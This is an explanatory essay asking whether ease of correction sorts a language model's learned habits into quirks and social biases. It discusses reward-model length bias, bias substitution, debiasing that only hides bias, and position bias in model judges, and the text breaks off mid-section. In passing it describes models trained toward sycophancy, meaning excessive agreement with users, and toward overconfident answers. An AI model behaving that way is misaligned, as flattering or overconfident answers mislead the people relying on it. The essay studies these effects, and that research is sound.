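# Stubborn quirks and easily fixed biases: can ease of correction sort a language model's learned dispositions into kinds?

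## The claim that quirks train away and social biases do not

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training instead of writing rules. Models also pick up habits that nobody asked for. Some overuse a few words or write longer answers than anyone needs. Some refer to a nurse as "she" and an engineer as "he" when the prompt doesn't indicate the person's gender.

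One possible way to sort a language model's learned habits is by how they respond to correction. The claim is that arbitrary quirks train away easily, while social biases resist training because they reflect real patterns in human text. Testing this claim requires defining three terms. A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not it shows at a given moment. A *quirk* is a learned habit that nobody intended and that people presume to be harmless and arbitrary. A *social bias* is a learned tendency to treat or describe people differently based on group, such as gender, race or dialect.

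### Where habits enter

Training usually runs in stages, and a habit can get in at any of them.

In pretraining, the longest stage, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of an enormous collection of text. Any regularity in the text helps with that, whether or not a person would call it knowledge. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how next-word prediction shapes what models do, traces both social biases and bad shortcuts to this training. In its example of a shortcut, a model that sees several sentences labelled by sentiment and then has to label a new one leans towards the most common label among the examples. *Language Models* (2023), a plain-language guide to the field, calls both sorts of pattern "quirks". English text mentions male politicians far more often than female ones, which roughly matches the world, but it also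 mentions black sheep more often than sheep of other colours, even though other colours are more common.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the network to imitate them. The model also learns to imitate whatever the writers of those answers have in common, including their layout and favorite phrases.

In preference training, people or another model look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give any answer a score, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty, β times a statistical distance between the new model and the one that training started from. The best solution has a simple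 form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Because of the exponential, a small preference in the reward model can become a strong habit in the language model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model gives one an extra 0.2 points for having a bulleted list. With β at 0.1, the optimal model produces the bulleted answer about seven times (e²) as often as the other.

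That taste may belong to the people who made the comparisons, or it may be a wrong guess about what they liked. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one however much data the developers collect. Methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons also pick up spurious correlations.

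### The argument and its nearest defenders

The *remediability criterion* is the claim that how easily a trait can be corrected shows which kind of trait it is. Its appeal is practical: a developer who finds a strange habit in a new model wants a cheap way to tell whether to worry, and trying to train the habit out is fairly cheap. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Quirks are arbitrary, so nothing else in the model depends on them.
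2. Social biases track real correlations in text, so other knowledge in the model depends on them.
3. A trait on which nothing depends is easy to remove, and a trait on which much depends is hard to remove.
4. Therefore ease of removal separates quirks from social biases.

People tend to leave out the second half of step 3, but without it social biases might be easy to remove too. This dependence is called *entanglement*, a statistical tie between an unwanted trait and something the model needs or is rewarded for, so that removing one disturbs the other.

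These steps are a reconstruction. Several authors hold one or two of them, but none of those cited below asserts the whole argument, and one holds a view that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion.

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the best account of why social biases should resist correction. Her example is a program that classifies people as good or bad with computers and has learned from its data to rate older people lower. If a programmer deletes age from the inputs, the program can still sort people much as before by using a proxy, an innocent-looking attribute that correlates with age, such as trust in Fox News. The programmer could delete the proxies too, but in a society with a history of discrimination, the best available indicators for a task are often proxies for group membership. A philosophy hiring committee that ignores publication records,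 because women make up a small share of published authors, gives up a measure it has some reason to trust. Deleting more proxies therefore lowers accuracy further, at least by existing standards of accuracy, which Johnson thinks the same history has shaped.

This account describes entanglement clearly, but in simple classifiers and human minds rather than language models. It also supports the criterion less than it first seems to, because Johnson holds that reasoning by proxy is everywhere. A program that recognises dogs in photographs, for example, uses pixel values as a proxy for shape, and shape as a proxy for being a dog. If proxies make social biases stubborn, they should make many non-social habits stubborn too. Johnson herself treats social and non-social biases as a single natural kind.

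*Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) makes the same point about social biases more loosely. It argues that useful patterns are hard to separate from biases because the biases are ingrained in how people express themselves and in the structure of language. It offers this as a general consideration, without an experiment to measure how hard the separation is.

For an experiment one has to go to Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, who studied features of a text that a classifier should not rely on, or not rely on alone. They sort these features with two counterfactual questions. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature:

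PN = P( label without the feature ≠ y | feature present, label = y )

The *probability of sufficiency* runs the other way. It is the chance that putting the feature into an example that lacks it would produce the label:

PS = P( label with the feature = y | feature absent, label ≠ y )

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing Spielberg with someone else leaves the review as positive or negative as it was. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" scores high on necessity, because deleting it may change the right answer, but low on sufficiency, because the word does not make a contradiction on its own.

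The team worked with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and a standard collection of sentence pairs. The model's task is to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The team planted an irrelevant feature by adding two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the examples and labeling 90% of those "neutral". The necessary feature was the overlap in words between the two sentences. They then tried to erase each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding the direction from which a simple classifier could read the feature and removing that direction. Erasing the exclamation marks did not significantly reduce accuracy. Erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds and greatly reduced accuracy on the difficult cases, such as pairs that share most of their words although neither sentence implies the other.

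So useless features were removed cleanly and useful ones were not, as step 3 predicts. Another result from Joshi and colleagues weakens this pattern slightly. They measured how easily a classifier could still detect each feature after three standard methods of debiasing. For the exclamation marks, a planted feature with no use, cutting the training data down to a balanced set lowered the detectability score from 47.6 to 10.2. The other two methods left the feature easy to detect, with scores of 42.9 and 48.5.

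The larger difficulty is that these experiments separate irrelevant features from necessary ones, which may not match the division between quirks and social biases. Word overlap, for example, is not a social bias. Nor does a real correlation make a feature necessary. In the paper's own illustration, film reviews that mention "Titanic" may tend to be positive, because search engines return positive reviews for famous films, but replacing the title with another does not make a review less positive. Gender and profession may be related in the same way in many tasks. Step 2 of the argument moves from "tracks a real correlation" to "other knowledge depends on it", which needs separate evidence in each case. Step 1 has the opposite weakness, since a quirk that looks arbitrary may be tied to knowledge the model needs. *Language Models* suggests that the prominence of black sheep in English, for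 instance, may come from the idiom "the black sheep of the family", which a competent model should know.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues against unlearning spurious correlations in general and in favour of richer use of context, but allows that social biases might be an exception because they do harm. It does not distinguish social biases by how well the remedy works, and considers balancing the data a limited solution for them and for other spurious correlations.

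### How strong the claim is meant to be

"Ease of correction separates quirks from biases" can mean at least three things, and a single awkward case does very different damage to each.

- **Definition.** Being easy to correct is what makes a trait a quirk, and being hard to correct is what makes it a social bias.
- **Evidence.** The two kinds differ in some other way, but ease is a reliable sign: from how one trait responds, an observer can infer its kind with good odds.
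- **Correlation.** Quirks are on the whole easier to correct than social biases, with no promise about any particular trait.

| | Easy to correct | Hard to correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Quirk** | Fits all three versions | One clear case refutes the definition. Many cases undo the inference "hard, so a social bias". Candidates: length bias, position bias, verbal habits, sycophancy |
| **Social bias** | One clear case refutes the definition. Many cases undo the inference "easy, so a quirk". Candidates: gender and other biases that light fine-tuning reduces | Fits all three versions |

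If quirks are by definition easy to correct, then even one stubborn quirk is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. A defender of the definition could reply that a stubborn habit, such as a preference for long answers, must be a social bias. But that preference doesn't treat any group of people differently from another, so calling it a social bias changes what the term means.

Individual exceptions don't refute the evidence version of the claim, because a test can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Its usefulness depends on the ratio between the share of quirks that are easy to correct and the share of social biases that are. Suppose, hypothetically, that these shares are 90% and 20%. Finding that a trait is easy to correct then multiplies the odds that it is a quirk by 4.5, which is useful evidence. If the shares were 60% and 50%, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.2. Quirks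 would still be easier to correct on average, but the correlation would be of almost no use to a developer.

Either inference in the table can fail while the other holds, and the consequences differ. Mistaking a stubborn quirk for a social bias wastes some effort, but someone who mistakes a quickly corrected social bias for a quirk may stop examining it.

Refuting the correlation would require a fair sample of traits in which quirks were no easier to correct than biases. Notorious cases are a skewed sample, because researchers write papers about the habits that gave them trouble and rarely about quirks that were quickly fixed. Four stubborn quirks are more than enough to refute the definition, and they weaken the evidence version somewhat, but they provide almost no evidence about the correlation.

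### What "easy to correct" means

All of this assumes that a trait simply is easy or hard. "Easy to correct" works more like "nearby", which has no meaning until someone adds a place and a means of transport. For a given model it is a relation between five things:

> Ease of correction is relative to an intervention, a measure, a limit on resources and a limit on side effects. A trait is easy to correct if the intervention brings its score on that measure below an agreed level, stays within the resource limit, and makes nothing else that people care about worse by more than the side-effect limit.

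The intervention may be an instruction in the prompt to avoid something. It may be a procedure around the model. For example, a developer who uses a *model judge*, a language model that compares or grades other models' answers, can run it twice with the order of the answers swapped. The intervention may also be fine-tuning, including *light fine-tuning*, which uses few examples or changes few parameters compared with the original training. Or it may be new training data, which requires repeating much of the training. A habit can easily be hard to correct with one of these interventions and trivial to correct with another, so any comparison between quirks and biases has to use the same intervention for both. Otherwise, a difference in ease of correction could come from the interventions rather than the habits.

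Whether a habit counts as easy to correct depends as much on how it is measured as on the intervention. Suppose a company's assistant describes all sorts of things as a "tapestry". Engineers spend an afternoon fine-tuning it on 300 corrected answers and check that its other skills have held up. Answers containing the word fall from 80 per thousand to one, so by this count the habit was easy to correct. Then a colleague counts the answers that contain any metaphor from cloth or weaving and finds that they fell only from 110 per thousand to 104, because the assistant has switched to phrases such as "rich fabric" and "interwoven threads". By this count the habit was hard to correct, although the model, training run, effort and side effects were the same. The definitional version of the criterion would therefore absurdly classify the habit as a harmless quirk on the first count and a social bias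 on the second.

Something very like this happened with real data in word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that related words lie close together. Earlier researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its position along the line from "she" to "he", and had devised methods that drastically reduced this number without hurting performance on tests of word similarity. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured bias differently. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters using only their debiased vectors. After one debiasing method, the clusters still matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. After a second method, they matched 85.6% of the time, compared with 100% before. "Nurse" no longer lay closer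 to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The bias that was easy to correct by the old measure largely remained by the new one. These percentages are for embeddings and may not carry over to present models, but relying on one measure is a problem for those models too.

The side effects of a correction can be just as hard to detect. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers penalise one bad feature in a reward model. The penalty may work, it may overcorrect and lower the real quality of the answers, or it may produce *bias substitution*, where training pushes the model towards another unwanted feature that correlates with the penalised one. In one of their experiments, a penalty on length shortened the answers but also made the model overconfident. They prove that these three outcomes can look identical on a fixed set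 of test answers, even to an evaluator who knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the retrained model writes different answers and the damage is in those. To tell the outcomes apart, an evaluator has to examine the retrained model's own answers and track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on mitigation and found none that reported the evidence needed to certify a success.

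That tally rests on their own reading of the 30 works. If it is roughly right, many published reports that a trait was easy to fix leave one of the five terms unspecified. This gap can matter for social biases too. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) claims to remove social biases while keeping a model's general capabilities, which would put it under "social bias, easy" in the table. But it also acknowledges that adjusting one bias shifts related ones. Race and religion, for instance, may share underlying features in the model. Such a shift can help or harm, depending on which way the related bias moves.

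### Suppression, removal and packed glass

Gonen and Goldberg say the older debiasing methods mostly hide the bias. Hiding a trait is *suppression*, which stops it from showing under the conditions tested but leaves its basis in the model. *Removal* takes away that basis, so the trait does not return under new prompts, indirect tests or further training.

Philosophers worked out much the same distinction for glass. On a simple theory, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. Johnston (1992), in *How to speak of the colors*, asks the reader to imagine a glass cup with packing inside that keeps it from deforming. The cup does not break when struck, but it "is still fragile". The packing, which is external to the cup, *masks* the fragility by bringing about a result incompatible with breaking. Alexander Bird, who called such a thing an antidote in a 1998 paper, restates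 in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004) that an object may have a disposition even when the matching "if struck, it would break" is false. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes an antidote as interfering in the chain of events that starts with the stimulus and would otherwise end with the disposition showing itself.

Glass-blowers can also make the glass itself less fragile by annealing a new joint, as Lewis (1997) mentions in passing in *Finkish Dispositions*. Annealing removes the fragility, or is a good step towards removing it, while packing only suppresses it.

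Johnston also gives a converse case: a solid gold chalice would shatter if dropped, but only because an angel has resolved to smash it. The chalice *mimics* fragility without being fragile. Similarly, a model that writes at great length because of a hidden instruction only mimics a disposition to verbosity, so deleting the instruction corrects nothing in the model.

The comparison with packing is close for instructions and outside procedures. A model told to leave gender out of a job reference may comply, but when the instruction is deleted, whatever it was disposed to write before comes back. Fine-tuning is harder to place because it changes the weights, and the weights are the model. Johnston defines a mask as extrinsic to the thing it masks, so fine-tuning cannot strictly be one, even when the new weights merely block an old habit at the last moment and leave its basis intact. Philosophers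 disagree about whether anything internal to an object can mask its dispositions, as *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* records. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject the idea for people who supposedly have a disposition to follow a rule that their other dispositions mask, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Applied to language models, their view suggests that a habit permanently blocked by new weights is no longer a disposition of the model.

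According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed cup is no longer disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break when struck without the packing, which is a different disposition. The usual answer is that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must share them, and an unpacked duplicate of the cup would break if struck. Critics of this principle argue that a key seems to lose its disposition to open a certain front door when somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

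Developers don't need to settle this question as long as they name the conditions. Using Choi and Gundersen's phrasing, they can say that a fine-tuned model may have lost the disposition to stereotype when someone asks it directly but kept the disposition to stereotype when it writes a story. To test whether a trait has been removed, developers can vary the conditions with fresh prompts, indirect measures like the clusters of Gonen and Goldberg, or a further round of training on something unrelated. If the trait returns in any of these tests, the earlier training only suppressed it. Each test in which it doesn't return makes removal more likely, but never certain.

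The argument for the criterion applies only if a correction removes a disposition rather than suppressing it. It predicts that removing a quirk disturbs nothing else, because nothing else depends on it, and that removing a social bias also removes other knowledge. Suppression doesn't test that prediction, because a ban on a word can work whether the word was an accident or a sign of something larger. A quick fix for a social bias is evidence against the criterion only if it removed the bias, and few reports of quick fixes test for that.

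## Length bias in reward models

A reward model has a *length bias* when it scores long answers higher than their quality warrants, and training on those scores makes a language model long-winded. Researchers have been trying to correct this quirk since at least 2023, so it is a natural first test of the claim that quirks are easy to train away.

### How length gets into the score

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

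P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores to lower the average of −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over all the comparisons. Length is not in this expression, but it helps to predict which answer people chose. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons from the AI company Anthropic in which the chosen answer is longer about 58% of the time.

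A reward model that used only word count could still beat chance on these comparisons by giving the longer answer a bonus of 0.32 points, because σ(0.32) is 0.58. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for scoring all answers equally, to 0.680. Real reward models also use the content of answers, but they judge some things badly, such as whether an obscure claim is true. Wherever people tend to choose the longer answer for reasons the model can't detect, length still helps predict their choice, and the model learns to use it during training.

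Preference training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.32/β), by the exponential formula in section 1. At β = 1 that factor is 1.38, which matches the 58-to-42 split in the comparisons. At β = 0.1, a value Zhao and colleagues use in part of their work, it is about 25, so if the two answers started out equally likely, the trained model would write the longer one 96% of the time.

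*Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023) are two early studies that documented length bias. *A Long Way to Go* found that length correlated with people's choices in the training data and with the reward models' scores, and that language models trained on those scores became verbose. The correlations alone don't show whether a reward model favors length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as thoroughness.

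A better test lengthens an answer without changing its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting changes an answer in other ways too, so they had the exaggerated version rewritten back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

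Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. People might share such a preference, and with lists they largely did, so the preference isn't an error in itself. A more useful measure is the *miscalibration rate*, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's, which averaged 39.4% over the five features. They also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so people on the whole slightly disliked these features in isolation, while the reward model favoured them.

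### Corrections and their measured effects

The crudest correction, which Singhal and colleagues tried, is a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word or token (a word or part of one). Shen and colleagues instead used a "product of experts", which combines two models during training so that one of them can capture the effect of length. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for the part of the score that correlates with length and one for quality.

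Zhao and colleagues object that the fixed penalty and ODIN both assume that the score rises with length in a straight line, so that the hundredth extra word adds as much as the first. They first train an ordinary reward model, which acquires the bias. They then train a second, very small network to predict the score from the answer's length alone, using whatever curve fits best. Finally, they retrain the reward model to predict people's choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the small one can detect any dependence on length that remains.

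In the fitted curve, scores rose almost linearly with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. A fixed penalty per unit of length that suits short answers would therefore be too large for long ones.

The corrected reward model became less accurate on comparisons where people had chosen the longer answer and more accurate where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the model got worse at judging quality, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would score 100% on the first group. That is a fair point, but accuracy would also drop there if the correction had removed real information that length carries, and accuracy on existing comparisons can't show which happened. Their stronger evidence comes from using the corrected scores to pick the best of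 eight answers and to train models. They report less verbose output and higher win rates on a measure that adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues change the training data instead. They look for comparisons in which neither answer shows the unwanted feature, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer so that it does, and add the new pair to the data with the original chosen answer still marked as better. They mix in ordinary comparisons so that the model doesn't train on rewritten text alone. After this fine-tuning, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' rate of preferring the exaggerated version and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between the features:

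| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

This is a rare case in which several habits received the same kind of correction. None of the five is a social bias, yet the results range from a large improvement to a slight deterioration. Length bias barely changed. With 100 human-judged pairs for each feature, 3.4 points is three or four pairs per model, so the true effect could well be zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had initially favoured lists no more than people did, and sycophancy less.

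Another method adjusts the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a local regression of score on length and subtract the fitted part. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

But this correlation pools answers to different questions, and a question about tax law calls for a longer answer than one about the capital of Peru. In training, a language model chooses only between possible answers to the same question. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers in that way, the four strongest reward models had all come to favour shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics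 problems, all five models favoured longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before. Using the adjusted scores to pick answers lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics by 3.6 points.

### How correcting one bias brings out another

A correction can also remove length bias completely and still lead to bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues describe this outcome mathematically, starting by defining how much a reward model depends on a feature.

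Take a fixed set of test answers and a list of measurable features, such as length and expressed confidence, and write Φ for the column of feature values of an answer. The *linear reliance* of the score r on the features is

g = ( E[ΦΦᵀ] )⁻¹ E[Φ r]

where E is the average over the test answers. These are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression of score on features. The standard correction for length is a projection, which subtracts the length term:

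corrected score = r − g(length) × length

If an evaluator repeats the regression on the same test answers, the coefficient on length will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the correction passes that check regardless of how it affects the language model.

What it does to the language model depends on how the features go together in that model's own answers. An invented example with two features, length and confidence, shows this. Measure both in standard deviations from the model's average before preference training, and suppose they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of −0.6, because long answers contain more hedging. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and β is 1. The original distribution is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y), where y holds the two features and Σ is their covariance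 matrix. Preference training multiplies it by exp(wᵀy/β), where w holds the weights. Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a new mean:

mean shift = Σw / β

Before the correction, length shifts by 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and confidence by −0.6 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.1. The table shows the same calculation for other weights on length.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
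|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0 (projection) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| −1 (heavy penalty) | 0.5 | −1.3 | 1.1 |

The projection makes answers shorter and raises confidence by 0.6 compared with no correction, although the weight on confidence is 0.5 in every row. The reward model already favoured confident answers before the correction, but it also rewarded length, and the hedging that comes with long answers held confidence down. Even with a weight of zero on length, answers get shorter, because rewarding confidence shortens them on its own. Only a weight of 0.3 on length would cancel that effect.

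The sign of the correlation between length and confidence also matters. If longer answers tended to be more confident, with a correlation of +0.6, setting the length weight to zero would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.1 to 0.5, so a correction aimed at length would reduce the shifts in both length and confidence.

To sort such results, Lamparth and colleagues call a feature *spurious* if, once the question and the other features are known, it makes no difference to the expected true quality of an answer. They then ask whether true quality rises or falls after the correction, and whether any spurious feature other than the target shifts:

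| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

If true quality depends on neither length nor confidence, the substitution made by the projection in the example does not change quality. Quality changes only if length is correlated with something that does affect it.

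The proof that a fixed test can't tell these outcomes apart adds such a feature. Let the score be length + confidence + quality, where only the third counts towards true quality, and let all three be uncorrelated among the test answers. The projection removes length and leaves confidence + quality. Now use this one corrected reward model to train four language models that differ only in how length goes with the other two features in their own answers. By the formula for the mean shift, correcting for length changes confidence by minus its correlation with length, divided by β, and changes quality by minus *its* correlation with length, divided by β. With β = 1:

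| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so any score that an evaluator computes from them must also be the same.

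The proof holds only if the test answers differ from what the language model would write. If they come from that model and β is known, an evaluator can weight each answer by exp(score/β) and estimate what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the model to answers it rarely wrote before. Standard benchmarks use fixed answers from other sources, so the proof applies to results on them, including the RewardBench result that Bharadwaj and colleagues offer as evidence that their correction did no harm.

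Two further problems make fixed tests less informative. First, corrections usually change the scale of the scores, which a test of ranking accuracy can't detect. Halving every score, for example, leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but a model trained on those scores behaves as though β had doubled. Second, when the true relation is curved, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, the regression coefficient depends on which test answers the evaluator picked. In a simulation with a quadratic term in the score, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of the targeted feature in the test answers. The estimated coefficient went from 1.0 to −1.4, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

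### The experiment with length penalties

Lamparth and colleagues found the overconfidence mentioned in section 1 when they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. In this method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each is rewarded according to how it compares with the rest. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran each setting four times from different random starts.

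| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change by a statistically reliable amount. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have reported that the penalty worked without side effects. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy didn't change during training in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage.

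The direction of the change fits the invented example. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. But the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence *caused* the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may leave the model less room to work out or mention the right fact. In the table of outcomes, any shift in another spurious feature together with a fall in quality counts as harmful substitution, even if most of the fall comes from the answers being shorter. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

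Similar damage may be common and go unnoticed. Of the 30 published works on mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five show true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-ran the methods. Another twelve report that quality rose in the trained model's own answers, but track too few other features to rule out that a second bias grew. The remaining thirteen don't measure the quality of those answers. None of the 30 measured the answers' confidence, although a length correction seems most likely to do harm there.

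The risk remains when a model is trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Park and colleagues (2024) add a length term to the objective of one such method, and the ideal solution is the same as with a fixed length penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that checking the trained models' own answers can tell the outcomes apart, provided the evaluator compares training with and without the correction and measures true quality and every other spurious feature. They recommend using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result would still show only that none of the *measured* features replaced the corrected one. Nobody can measure true quality directly, which is why developers train reward models, so the check also depends on how well the evaluator's substitute measure tracks quality.

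### Is length arbitrary at all?

A reward model might score three answers to a question about descaling a kettle. The first takes 40 words and leaves out that the kettle needs rinsing afterwards. The second takes 90 words and includes the rinsing. The third takes 150 words, and the extra 60 only praise the question and explain that many people own kettles. The reward model should prefer the second answer to the first, so only a preference for the third over the second is a quirk. A reward model that can't reliably tell content from padding will reward both increases in length, and a correction with the same limitation will penalise both.

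Lamparth and colleagues accept that length is partly informative. They say it contributes to quality directly, through completeness, and also varies with hedging and sycophancy. By their own definition, that makes length relevant to quality and so not spurious. The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted weakly supports the same conclusion. It rises steeply among short answers and levels off among long ones, as one would expect if the first few sentences add content and later ones add little. But the curve describes the reward model's scores, and a biased reward model could produce the same curve for reasons unrelated to quality.

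Developers can test how much of the preference for length is worth keeping by subtracting a quarter of the length term, then half, then three quarters, and measuring true quality each time. If some partial correction improves on no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction lowers quality, the length term contained useful information. Quality fell in some settings in studies that balanced their training comparisons by length, including that of Singhal and colleagues, but those studies didn't include this test, so either explanation could account for their results.

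Correcting for length can go too far. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Fein and colleagues (2026) that some leading newer reward models favour short answers, so much that a correct but wordy solution to a mathematics problem is less likely to beat a wrong but concise one. They attribute this to the models' developers selecting training data with length in mind.

So it isn't hard to change how a reward model treats length. A penalty shortens answers on demand, a regression can bring the pooled correlation close to zero, and careful data selection can reverse the preference. But it has proved hard to remove the unwarranted part of the preference without changing anything else. By the definition in section 1, then, length bias is easy to correct only if the side-effect limit is loose.

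This affects how good a counterexample length bias is. A defender of the remediability criterion could reply that length was never arbitrary, so the bias was never a quirk and its stubbornness doesn't count against the criterion. That reply has some force, because under Step 1 of the argument nothing else in the model depends on a quirk, and a good deal depends on length. Step 3, that traits are hard to remove when much depends on them, fits this evidence fairly well.

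But the reply defeats the criterion's purpose. Length bias isn't a social bias either, so a developer who inferred that it was one because it was hard to correct would still be wrong. And a preference for long-winded answers looks exactly like an arbitrary habit until someone investigates what it is tied to. If developers have to do that before calling a trait a quirk, they can no longer tell which kind of trait it is from how it responds to correction.

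## Position bias in model judges

A model judge has a *position bias* when its verdict on two answers depends on which one it reads first. This bias is clearly arbitrary, because the order of the answers doesn't affect their quality. Length bias is a less clear case, since the extra words in a longer answer can make it better. If arbitrary habits are easy to train away, position bias should be among the easiest to remove.

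### Two measures that can disagree

To test for position bias, developers give a judge the same two answers in both orders. *Consistency* is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer both times. To measure the direction of the bias, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) takes only the inconsistent pairs and calculates the share in which the judge preferred whichever answer came first, with 0.5 indicating balance.

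Position bias can be measured by consistency, which is how often a judge keeps its verdict when the two answers swap places, or by direction, which is how evenly its flips split between favouring the first answer and the second. A judge that flips on 40% of pairs, half towards each position, scores perfectly on direction but badly on consistency. One that flips on only 4%, always towards the first answer, scores well on consistency but badly on direction. *Pair Difficulty Matters* had six small judges compare texts that people had already rated. The two measures didn't track each other, and neither tracked how well a judge's ranking matched the human one.

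Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported one of the early measurements in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers. Rows add up to slightly less than 100% where a judge gave its verdict in the wrong format.

| Judge | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
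| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

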